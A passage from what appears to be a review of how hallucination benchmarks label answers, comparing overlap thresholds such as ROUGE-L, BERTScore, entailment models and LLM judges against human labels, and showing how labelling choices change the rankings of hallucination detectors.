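For each generator, Valjakka and colleagues tried every overlap threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the human labels. They call this an oracle threshold because finding it requires the human labels that the overlap score is supposed to replace. The agreement measured at this threshold is also an optimistic estimate, since the best of 101 candidates may suit these 300 answers by luck.

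To check for that, they also used cross-validation. They divided each generator's answers into three parts, chose the best threshold on two and applied it to the third, and repeated this so that each part was held out once. This way, no answer influenced the threshold used to label it. The table gives the results for ROUGE-L.

| Generator | Oracle threshold | κ with oracle threshold | κ with cross-validation | False positives / false negatives (oracle) |
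|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 15 / 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 27 / 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 6 / 83 |

The best thresholds, chosen from candidates that included the customary 0.3 and 0.5, are far below both and give only about half the agreement that two people reach. Cross-validation lowers κ only slightly, so an unlucky choice of threshold doesn't explain the low agreement.

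With a two-word reference, an overlap threshold of 0.03 does little more than check whether the answer shares a word with the reference. A right answer can pass with up to 131 words, which is more than Mistral's output limit allowed, and a wrong answer that shares one of the two words can pass with up to 64.

Longer references don't solve the problem. One question asks what colour Greek and Roman statues were when they were made, and a reference answer is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues". One model answered that they were painted in bright, vivid colours and went on for about 80 words. Both annotators accepted this answer, but its ROUGE-L score is about 0.16. The wrong answer "Greek and Roman statues were white marble" (an invented example) would score 0.63 because it repeats the first five words of the reference.

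With their best thresholds, the ROUGE-L labels mostly err by missing hallucinations, including 83 of the 153 in Mistral's answers. At the customary threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L can instead label many acceptable answers wrong, as *The Illusion of Progress* found with 200 answers from Mistral-7B to questions that people had typed into Google. Three annotators graded each answer, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply that people considered 70 answers wrong. ROUGE-L labelled 167 wrong, including 100 that people accepted. GPT-4o mini, used as a model judge, labelled 91 wrong, including 24 that people accepted. Each method missed three wrong answers. Agreement with the human grades (κ) was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge.

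In discussing this result, the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, but the paper's figures show the reverse. The researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods conflicted, so both would probably match human judgement more closely on an ordinary sample. Santilli and colleagues, too, found that agreement with human labels is sensitive to the threshold.

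Valjakka and colleagues' test was hard for overlap scores because it applied a single threshold to three datasets, although the best threshold depends on reference length, and because it let the models answer at length. Simple rules do much better on short factual answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used containment, and a manual check of 750 responses in five languages showed that the rule was right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

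Researchers can also make the answers short. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, prompts models to use a fixed list format. A program then splits each list into its elements, pairs them with the reference elements and accepts a pair if its ROUGE-1 score is above 0.5. On a question about which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022, the model got three of the four titles right, and both the overlap rule and a model judge scored it 0.75. With short names, most pairs either match exactly or have nothing in common. The two methods still disagree when a longer element is wrong only in its year, because the remaining words match.

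*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measured how much the form of an answer can affect its token F1. GPT-4o mini answered questions about long conversations under three prompts, and its average F1 was 18.7% with one and 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness. The change of prompt could also have changed which answers were right, but that is unlikely to account for most of a near-threefold rise.

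Researchers still use the customary thresholds. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tests a detector against labels from token F1 and ROUGE-L, both with a threshold of 0.5, and from a model judge. Reporting all three is better than relying on one, but agreement between the two overlap scores adds little evidence because they share most of their weaknesses.

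### One set of answers, many hallucination rates

Errors in the labels change the measured hallucination rate. Each false positive adds one hallucination to the count and each false negative removes one. If people find H hallucinations in N answers, an automatic labeller will report

$$\text{measured rate}=\frac{H+\text{false positives}-\text{false negatives}}{N}$$

The annotator found hallucinations in 153 of Mistral's 300 answers. ROUGE-L, with its best threshold, missed 83 of these and wrongly flagged 6 others. It therefore gives a hallucination rate of (153 + 6 − 83)/300 = 76/300, or 25.3%, about half the annotator's 51%. The next table shows the same calculation for other labellers on the same 300 answers, using the error counts published by Valjakka and colleagues.

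| Labeller | False positives | False negatives | Measured hallucination rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 51.0% | – |
| ROUGE-L, oracle threshold | 6 | 83 | 25.3% | 0.412 |
| BERTScore, oracle threshold | 34 | 54 | 44.3% | 0.415 |
| Strict entailment | 138 | 2 | 96.3% | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 144 | 0 | 99.0% | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 40 | 17 | 58.7% | 0.619 |
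| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 28 | 18 | 54.3% | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 24 | 20 | 52.3% | 0.706 |

BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it can give credit for synonyms. Its best thresholds were 0.84 and 0.85. METEOR and BARTScore, two other similarity scores, agreed with human judgement about as poorly.

Strict entailment uses a language model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the response follows from the reference answer. It labels the response a hallucination if the estimated probability is below 0.5. Almost no response passes this test. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model replied that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. The reference answer is just "Melbourne", and nothing about a river or a state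 capital follows from that. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised κ for Mistral's answers to 0.395, which is still no better than ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave Mistral's answers almost the same number of wrong labels, 89 and 88, yet their rates are 19 points apart. BERTScore's rate is closer to the human one because more of its errors cancel out. A plausible rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right. The errors also don't cancel to the same extent for every generator, so an automatic labeller can put the models in the wrong order:

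| Labeller | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| ROUGE-L, oracle thresholds | 26.3% | 32.3% | 25.3% |
| BERTScore, oracle thresholds | 40.0% | 49.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |

By the human labels, Gemma hallucinated least. Both similarity scores rank it worst, and ROUGE-L ranks Mistral, the model that hallucinated most, as the best. GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness prompt ranks the models in the same order as the human labels, though it overestimates Mistral's rate. The threshold for each similarity score was tuned separately for each generator, so a shared threshold would give different figures. But a method that reverses the ranking even after tuning on human labels is a poor choice for comparing models. Researchers can correct a rate for label errors only if they know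 the errors for each model.

Raw agreement can hide these failures. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt matched the annotator on 156 of Mistral's 300 answers, or 52%, but labelling every answer a hallucination would have matched on 51%. Its κ was 0.021, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model judges, found that the average gap between raw agreement and κ ranged from about 10 percentage points on one benchmark to 39 on another. It recommends reporting κ or a similar chance-corrected measure as the main figure.

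### Telling a judge what counts as wrong

Model judges have done well in broader comparisons too. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models. The metrics often failed to match human judgement, and model judges, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall. But the two GPT-5.4 rows for Mistral's answers show that the same judge can be nearly useless or fairly good, depending on its instructions.

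Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and tells the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt tells the judge to look for contradictions and false specific details, and not to treat a detail as wrong just because it is missing from the reference. With GPT-5-mini as judge, switching from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt raised κ from 0.53 to 0.76 for Llama's answers, from 0.50 to 0.77 for Gemma's and from 0.19 to 0.63 for Mistral's.

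The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and better organized, with numbered rules and a series of yes-or-no questions. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
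|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | κ = 0.409 (266 false positives, 13 false negatives) | κ = 0.305 (317 false positives, 15 false negatives) |
| Factual correctness | κ = 0.714 (60 false positives, 67 false negatives) | κ = 0.739 (56 false positives, 60 false negatives) |

Changing the judge's criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised its agreement with human judgement (κ) by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure barely improved agreement under factual correctness and reduced it under faithfulness, perhaps because the judge applied the unsuitable criterion more thoroughly. An even longer factual-correctness prompt, with rules for special cases, brought no consistent improvement.

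The 0.025 gain from structure is within ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5-mini labelled Llama's answers with the same structured prompt in both the main experiment and this one, and κ was 0.756 in the first and 0.811 in the second.

Wording can still affect a judge's labels when the criterion stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording. To allow for random variation, it compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect met the researchers' standard for being large enough to matter. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, switching between the two factual-correctness prompts changed the labels of 4.3% of the answers, while changing the criterion changed about 30% or more.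 Choosing the right criterion matters more, but a study should also fix and publish the exact prompt.

### Two strong judges, one prompt

Valjakka and colleagues tested two frontier models as judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which applied the faithfulness prompt very differently. GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral's 147 acceptable answers as hallucinations, while Claude labelled only 28. Across the three generators, κ was between 0.02 and 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.69 and 0.74 for Claude. With the factual-correctness prompt, the judges were much closer, with κ between 0.62 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.71 and 0.76 for Claude.

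The faithfulness prompt, read literally, requires a judge to reject the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed this instruction more closely, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is the weaker judge. Claude's labels were closer to what a person checking facts would say. The experiment doesn't show why the two differ. A researcher who wanted to measure factual correctness but wrote a faithfulness prompt wouldn't notice the mistake from Claude's labels, while GPT-5.4's labels would give a hallucination rate of 99%.

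Many judge prompts don't fully define what counts as correct. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint*, the judge must decide whether an answer is "factually correct compared to the ground-truth answer" and be strict on factual content. The prompt doesn't cover true details that the reference lacks, so one judge might accept them and another might not.

All seven small judges passed a check of six simple cases, including a right answer with a true extra detail and a right answer with a false one. Yet with the same factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. By its labels, Mistral's hallucination rate was 12.7%. A judge can apply a rule correctly to a few clear examples and still fail on real answers, which may be long or contain errors that the judge doesn't recognize.

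### Removing the elaborations

If a faithfulness prompt penalizes true additions, then deleting them should reduce the number of false positives. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced each answer to its core. It could only delete words, not add, change or reorder them.
2. People checked that the short version still gave the same answer to the question. They rejected two of the extractions, which left 138 pairs.
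3. GPT-5-mini labelled both versions with the faithfulness prompt.

One question was which animals can learn to speak as well as the average human. The model's full answer was that no animal can, followed by a long explanation of vocal anatomy and brain structure. The core version kept only the statement that no animal can. GPT-5-mini labelled the full answer a hallucination but accepted the core version.

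The shortened answers averaged 16 words, down from 48. The judge had wrongly rejected 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%), but it rejected only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It accepted 45 answers that it had rejected at full length and rejected 4 that it had accepted.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the question, the reference and the instructions stayed the same. It shows that elaboration accounts for more than half of this judge's false positives on these answers, but not for the 28 that the judge rejected in both versions. Deletion removed polite openings and remarks about being an AI as well as factual details, so the experiment can't show which kind of extra text caused the most false positives.

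### Long answers, stronger models and human error

Agreement between people and model judges falls as answers get longer. The three best judges with the factual-correctness prompt (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of at most 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

The models' output limits made labelling harder by cutting off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text. The annotators and judges labelled these as they stood. On complete answers, the three judges had a κ of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the second annotator's 0.83. On truncated answers, they had 0.53 to 0.58, compared with the second annotator's 0.75. So a good judge with the right prompt comes close to a person on short answers but not on long ones. Length may not be the only cause, because 192 of the truncated answers came from TruthfulQA, where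 the two people also agreed least.

All the answers came from three small models, and the references were short and in English. Judges can also agree well with people when grading much stronger models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators graded responses from Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, using the same three-way criteria as a GPT-5.6 Sol judge. The judge agreed with the annotators at a κ of 0.82 to 0.88 and ranked the models in the same order. It gave all four models 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more credit than the annotators did, with the largest gap for its own answers. The difference is too small to establish favouritism, but it is a good reason to prefer a judge that isn't among the models under test.

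The errors don't always go in that direction. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge agreed well with 200 labels that one of the researchers had checked (κ = 0.86), but it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. It underestimated the model's accuracy by 6.3 points under ordinary conditions and 9.3 points with a cue meant to help the model recall the answer. The cue's measured benefit was therefore 20.1 points by the judge's labels and an estimated 23.1 points by the checked ones (95% interval 11.8 to 29.9). That estimate is very uncertain, but a judge's bias may not cancel out when researchers compare two conditions.

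Human labels also contain errors. Valjakka and colleagues used one person's labels as the standard throughout and didn't resolve the 29 disagreements with the second annotator, so even a perfect labeller would probably have a κ below 1. Annotators also have many details to check in long answers. The accepted answer about statues, for example, also describes a painting technique called "flesh-toning", and the researchers kept no record of how often the annotators looked up such details. If an annotator missed a false detail and a judge caught it, the judge's correct label would count as a false positive.

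The labels also measure only factual correctness. The 144 "false positives" from GPT-5.4 might be correct if the standard were faithfulness, but testing that would require people to relabel the answers for faithfulness. Faithfulness labels can be hard to produce. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether long source texts supported each sentence of a response. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

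Valjakka and colleagues recommend first testing any automatic labeller on a small sample that humans have labelled using the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure.

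## Does the threshold change which hallucination detector looks best?

A hallucination detector predicts whether a response is fabricated without seeing the reference answer, so it can be used on questions nobody has answered yet. Researchers need labels to test those predictions. Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers usually use an overlap threshold or a model judge instead. If the resulting labels are wrong, a worse detector can score higher than a better one.

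### How researchers test a detector

A typical test has four steps:

1. A generator answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions that have reference answers.
2. An overlap rule or a model judge compares each answer with its reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the reference.
4. The researchers calculate the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one.

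With *s* for the suspicion score,

$$\text{AUROC}=P\left(s_{\text{wrong}}>s_{\text{right}}\right)$$

If a test has three right answers and two wrong ones, there are six right-wrong pairs to compare. A detector that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC can compare detectors with different scales, and nobody has to choose a cutoff for flagging an answer. Researchers often call AUROC threshold-independent for this reason, but it still depends on the overlap threshold τ in step 2. Moving τ shifts answers between the right and wrong groups, which changes the pairs.

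Many detectors rely on the probabilities that the generator assigns to its own words. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens and treats a low product as suspicious. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, so a long answer isn't suspicious merely for being long. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A probe is a small classifier trained on the generator's internal activations to predict the label.

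The difference between sequence probability and perplexity matters a good deal here because perplexity adjusts for answer length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer has one of 0.12, but both have a perplexity of 1.11.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, published between 2020 and early 2026 in one large archive of language research. Of these, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of the 61 checked those labels against human judgement. Model judges were the most common source of labels, used in 26 papers, and 19 papers used overlap scores.

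Papers still differ in how they label hallucinations. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) tests its detector against labels from ROUGE-L with a threshold of "at least 0.5". *DRIFT* (2026) calls string matching unreliable and uses GPT-4o as the judge, at a higher cost. AUROCs from these two papers therefore can't be compared with each other.

### One set of answers, eleven ways to label them

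Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters by changing only the labels. Four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, SimpleQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The prompt, taken from Farquhar and colleagues, asked for a complete sentence. Santilli's team then ran eight detectors on the answers, plus answer length as a baseline. They labelled the answers using seven kinds of scoring method, some at several thresholds, for a total of eleven labelling rules.

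The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling rule. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed rank the most. Answer length was competitive with the real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from numerical similarity of meaning, but it ranked last when a model judge supplied the labels.

To check which labels were reliable, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The table shows each rule's agreement (κ) with one of the four annotators. Agreement with the other three was very similar.

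| Labelling rule | All 450 answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Model judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| The other three annotators | 0.83–0.85 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.64–0.78 |

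At a threshold of 0.5, the ROUGE-L labels are unrelated to human judgments. The length limits derived earlier imply that a full sentence rarely scores 0.5 against a reference of one or two words, so the rule marks nearly every answer as incorrect. An AUROC computed from these labels depends on the few answers that happened to pass.

Lowering the threshold doesn't always improve agreement with the annotator. On SimpleQA, labels at a threshold of 0.3 matched the annotator's much better than labels at 0.1, probably because a small model gets most of these hard questions wrong and a low threshold counts many of its wrong answers as correct. A threshold tuned on TriviaQA would therefore be a bad choice for SimpleQA.

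The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (κ = 0.85), but two details of the set-up may have helped it. The judge and the generator both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, though this is probably not the main explanation, since AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check factual consistency, reached 0.82. The annotators also had to decide only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. "Paris, founded in 1887" would probably pass, because the reference "Paris" doesn't contradict the date. The judge's score therefore shows that it can recognize the right core answer, which is easier than finding every fabricated detail.

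### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

Bad labels don't by themselves explain why the order changed. Santilli and colleagues prove that if the labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order of the detectors intact. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *q* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

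$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(p+q-1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5\right)$$

The factor p + q − 1 depends only on the labels, so it shrinks every detector's advantage over guessing by the same proportion. As long as the factor is positive, the best detector is still expected to rank first, but the gaps between detectors are smaller and, in a small test, may be too small to distinguish from random variation.

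*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula. If each label has a probability *r* of being flipped, the measured AUROC is the true AUROC times (1 − 2*r*), plus *r*. With *r* = 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.82.

The two formulas agree only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Random label errors lower the score more when the generator is rarely wrong. Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 10% of the labels flip. The group labelled wrong then contains 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so q is only 0.5, and the 0.90 falls to about 0.70.

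The ranking of detectors can change when labelling errors and a detector's scores have a common cause. Answer length is a likely one, because ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong and detectors based on sequence probability tend to flag them. Such a detector then scores higher partly because its mistakes match the labelling errors.

A made-up example with nine answers shows how large the effect can be. Each question has a two-word reference answer. Right answers contain both words in order, and wrong answers contain neither. Answers are labeled correct if their ROUGE-L score reaches 0.3, which a right answer does only if it has at most 11 words. The example compares an ideal detector, which rates every wrong answer as more suspicious than every right one, with a detector that only counts words.

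| Words in the answer | Truth | ROUGE-L label | Ideal detector's suspicion (9 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Right | 2 |
| 7 | Right | Right | 5 |
| 12 | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| 14 | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| 18 | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 7 |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| 17 | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

The true labels give 18 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The ideal detector orders all 18 correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The word counter orders 9 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

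The ROUGE-L labels give 14 pairs. The ideal detector gets 10 of them right, or 0.71, while the useless word counter gets 13, or 0.93.

If the labeller had made the same number of mistakes but picked the four right answers at random, the expected figures would be 0.71 for the ideal detector and 0.50 for the word counter. The ideal detector does equally badly in both cases because its scores don't depend on length. Only the word counter scores higher when length also causes the labeller's mistakes.

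Santilli and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Across their answers, length had a rank correlation of between −0.7 and −0.5 with the ROUGE-L labels, depending on the threshold, −0.9 with sequence probability, and about zero with the model judge's labels. A probe trained on the ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with zero for one trained on the judge's labels. The first probe had apparently learned to recognize long answers, so bad labels can do harm in training, before the test begins.

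Length is the easiest shared cause to measure, but rare words could have a similar effect, since they lower both the generator's probabilities and its overlap with the reference. Using a model as the judge can also cause this problem. If the same model labels the answers and supplies the suspicion scores, it may make the same mistake in both, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

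### When answer length beats the detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, with labels from GPT-4o mini on a larger scale. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, this time without the accompanying passages. The table shows seven of the nine detection methods on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with each method's rank among the nine in brackets.

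| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 (1st) | 0.634 (6th) |
| Effective rank | 0.925 (2nd) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.890 (3rd) | 0.643 (5th) |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 (4th) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (5th) | 0.584 (7th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (6th) | 0.729 (1st) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 (7th) | 0.645 (4th) |

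Effective rank measures how varied the generator's internal activations are, and Eigenscore, the detector from *INSIDE*, measures how much they vary between sampled answers. Averaged over the three datasets, answer length ranks first for both generators with ROUGE-L labels, ahead of these two detectors, even though it only counts words. When the labels come from the judge instead, semantic entropy ranks first for both generators.

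The error rates help explain the gap. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. The models often ignored the prompt's instruction to answer "as briefly as possible". The few answers that ROUGE-L accepted were presumably the short ones, so a detector could do well just by picking out short answers. Repeating the answers four times, which lowers their ROUGE-L scores, raised one AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

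The paper's headline claim, that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance, is harder to defend. It comes from perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 in the table. The researchers divided the difference, 0.268, by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a fall, gives 31%. They use the usual method elsewhere in the paper, so the fall for effective rank on Llama's answers appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. The version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 still includes the 45.9% figure.

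Neither percentage means much, because guessing already scores an AUROC of 0.5. With the judge's labels, perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084, so the headline figure arguably understates the problem for this detector. This was the largest fall among the 36 combinations of detector, generator and dataset. In eight of the 36, the AUROC was higher with the judge's labels, and on Llama's answers, perplexity and semantic entropy both did slightly better on average. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore wrong, but its evidence that the ranking depends on the labels is strong.

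The evidence for trusting the judge comes partly from the 200 human-checked answers described earlier. All of them came from Mistral on NQ-Open, the combination with the 45.9% fall, so the exact agreement figures don't apply to the other five combinations of generator and dataset. The preprint wrongly calls ROUGE highly precise in two places, and the researchers corrected only one for the published version.

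### Is length a bias or a clue?

With the judge's labels, answer length ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' study but still performed respectably in *The Illusion of Progress*. When the prompt included five example questions with short answers, the best length measure reached an average AUROC of 0.751 on Llama's answers and 0.713 on Mistral's, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

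The researchers conclude that length often performs as well as or better than sophisticated detectors. That is fair for some of them, but semantic entropy still did better than length on average for both generators. The best length measure also differed between the generators. For Llama it was the variation in length between sampled answers, which came last of all the methods listed for Mistral. Someone choosing a length measure in advance couldn't have counted on picking the best one.

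Different prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A model that has to answer in a full sentence writes one even when it is uncertain, whereas a model that has to be brief can give just a name when its confidence is high and may start explaining when it is low. In one experiment in *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers were more than twice as long as right ones when the prompt asked for brevity, but their average lengths were nearly identical when it asked for detail.

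So length can help identify wrong answers, and using it in a detector is not necessarily a flaw. But overlap labels greatly exaggerate how useful it is, as the drop from 0.934 to 0.634 suggests.

Some of the clue may also have little to do with fabrication, because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. With the five examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and a detector is scored as correct when it flags those refusals. The paper doesn't report an AUROC that excludes them.

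### The best detectors lose the most

Both studies evaluate the detectors with automatic labels and use people only to check a sample of those labels. Ilia and Aziz instead ranked seven detectors by human labels and measured how much the ranking changed under automatic labels. Four small models from the Llama and Qwen families each answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. This gave 12 combinations of model and question set, with 100 answers each. Ilia and Aziz grouped the automatic labellers into good, medium and bad by how closely they matched the human labels.

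The detector that was best by human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in all 12 combinations with good labellers, but worse than fourth in 9 of them with bad labellers. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.82 by human labels, and the worst, which measures how widely the generator's probability spreads over possible answers, had 0.67. With bad labellers, the worst detector's AUROC rose to about 0.96 and its average rank was 1.3, while the best detector's average rank fell to 6.3.

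Changing the overlap threshold can move a labeller into a different performance group. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was one of the three best labellers, along with two model judges. With a threshold of 0.3, it was in the medium group.

Part of this pattern would appear even without any shared bias. Random label errors shrink every detector's lead over guessing by the same proportion, so a detector with a larger lead loses more points. With only 100 answers, the detector that ranks first by human labels has also probably had some luck, and it would tend to slip under any other set of labels, including a second person's. Ilia and Aziz found similar patterns in random subsamples, but subsamples of the same 100 answers can't remove that luck. Still, luck seems unlikely to explain a rise from last place almost to first.

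A labeller's overall accuracy was only a rough guide to whether it ranked detectors correctly. Among labellers that matched people well, some reproduced the human ranking of detectors much better than others. This can happen because two labellers can make the same number of mistakes on different kinds of answers. Wrongly rejecting answers that a detector rates as reliable lowers that detector's measured performance, while wrongly rejecting answers it already rates as suspect raises it.

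### Picking the labels to suit the detector

Since the labels affect the ranking, a researcher with a new detector could try several labelling rules and publish the most favourable result. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this would help. For each detector, they looked for the labelling rule and threshold that made it look best, then compared that result with the average over several model judges.

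| Detector | In the top three, by the average of several judges | In the top three, by the most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% of tests | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Researchers have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and can cite a precedent for most of them, so unless a paper reports results at several thresholds, readers can't tell whether its threshold was chosen to make a detector look better. This doesn't show that anyone has done so on purpose.

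Model judges reduce this effect but don't eliminate it, because their labels vary between runs and prompts. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's measured performance could reach 0.04, about twice semantic entropy's lead over the best length measure in the comparison above. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. By their estimate, using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

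Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also point out that detector rankings become unstable as the correctness threshold moves, but they see a more basic problem in the fact that most detectors measure whether a model agrees with itself. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is low and the answer looks safe, however good the labels are. AUROC averages over all errors, so a detector can score well by catching those where the model is uncertain and still miss most confident fabrications. Changing the overlap threshold cannot fix this, which is a serious limitation when measuring confident fabrication.

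### Where the threshold mattered less

Sometimes the threshold changes the scores but not the ranking. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave models two accounts of the same event or topic and asked them to copy out the clauses on which the accounts agree, those on which they conflict, and those that appear in only one. An extracted clause counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the expected clause reaches the threshold. The paper reports results at three thresholds for Gemma-4-31B and for a version of Qwen-3-8B that the researchers trained for the task. Each cell gives Gemma's F1 score and then Qwen's, in percent.

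| Type of clause | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 61.1 / 60.0 | 58.3 / 56.1 | 56.1 / 54.2 |
| Conflict | 48.6 / 50.8 | 46.5 / 48.3 | 44.8 / 46.6 |
| Only in the first account | 75.6 / 79.3 | 74.2 / 77.7 | 72.6 / 76.1 |
| Only in the second account | 76.8 / 81.5 | 75.4 / 80.0 | 74.0 / 78.7 |

Every score falls by about 3 to 6 points as the threshold rises. But Gemma leads on agreement at all three thresholds, and Qwen leads on the other three types.

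This comparison helps show when a threshold is harmless, but it covers only two models on a copying task, so it can't show that rankings of hallucination detectors stay the same when the threshold changes. The correct output is a clause copied word for word, so it has the same length as the reference and scores close to 1, while a wrong clause usually scores far lower. Few scores lie between 0.60 and 0.90, and a correct answer can't fail for being wordy.

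Detectors show similar stability when answers have the same form as their references, as in Kuhn and colleagues' tests with very short answers.

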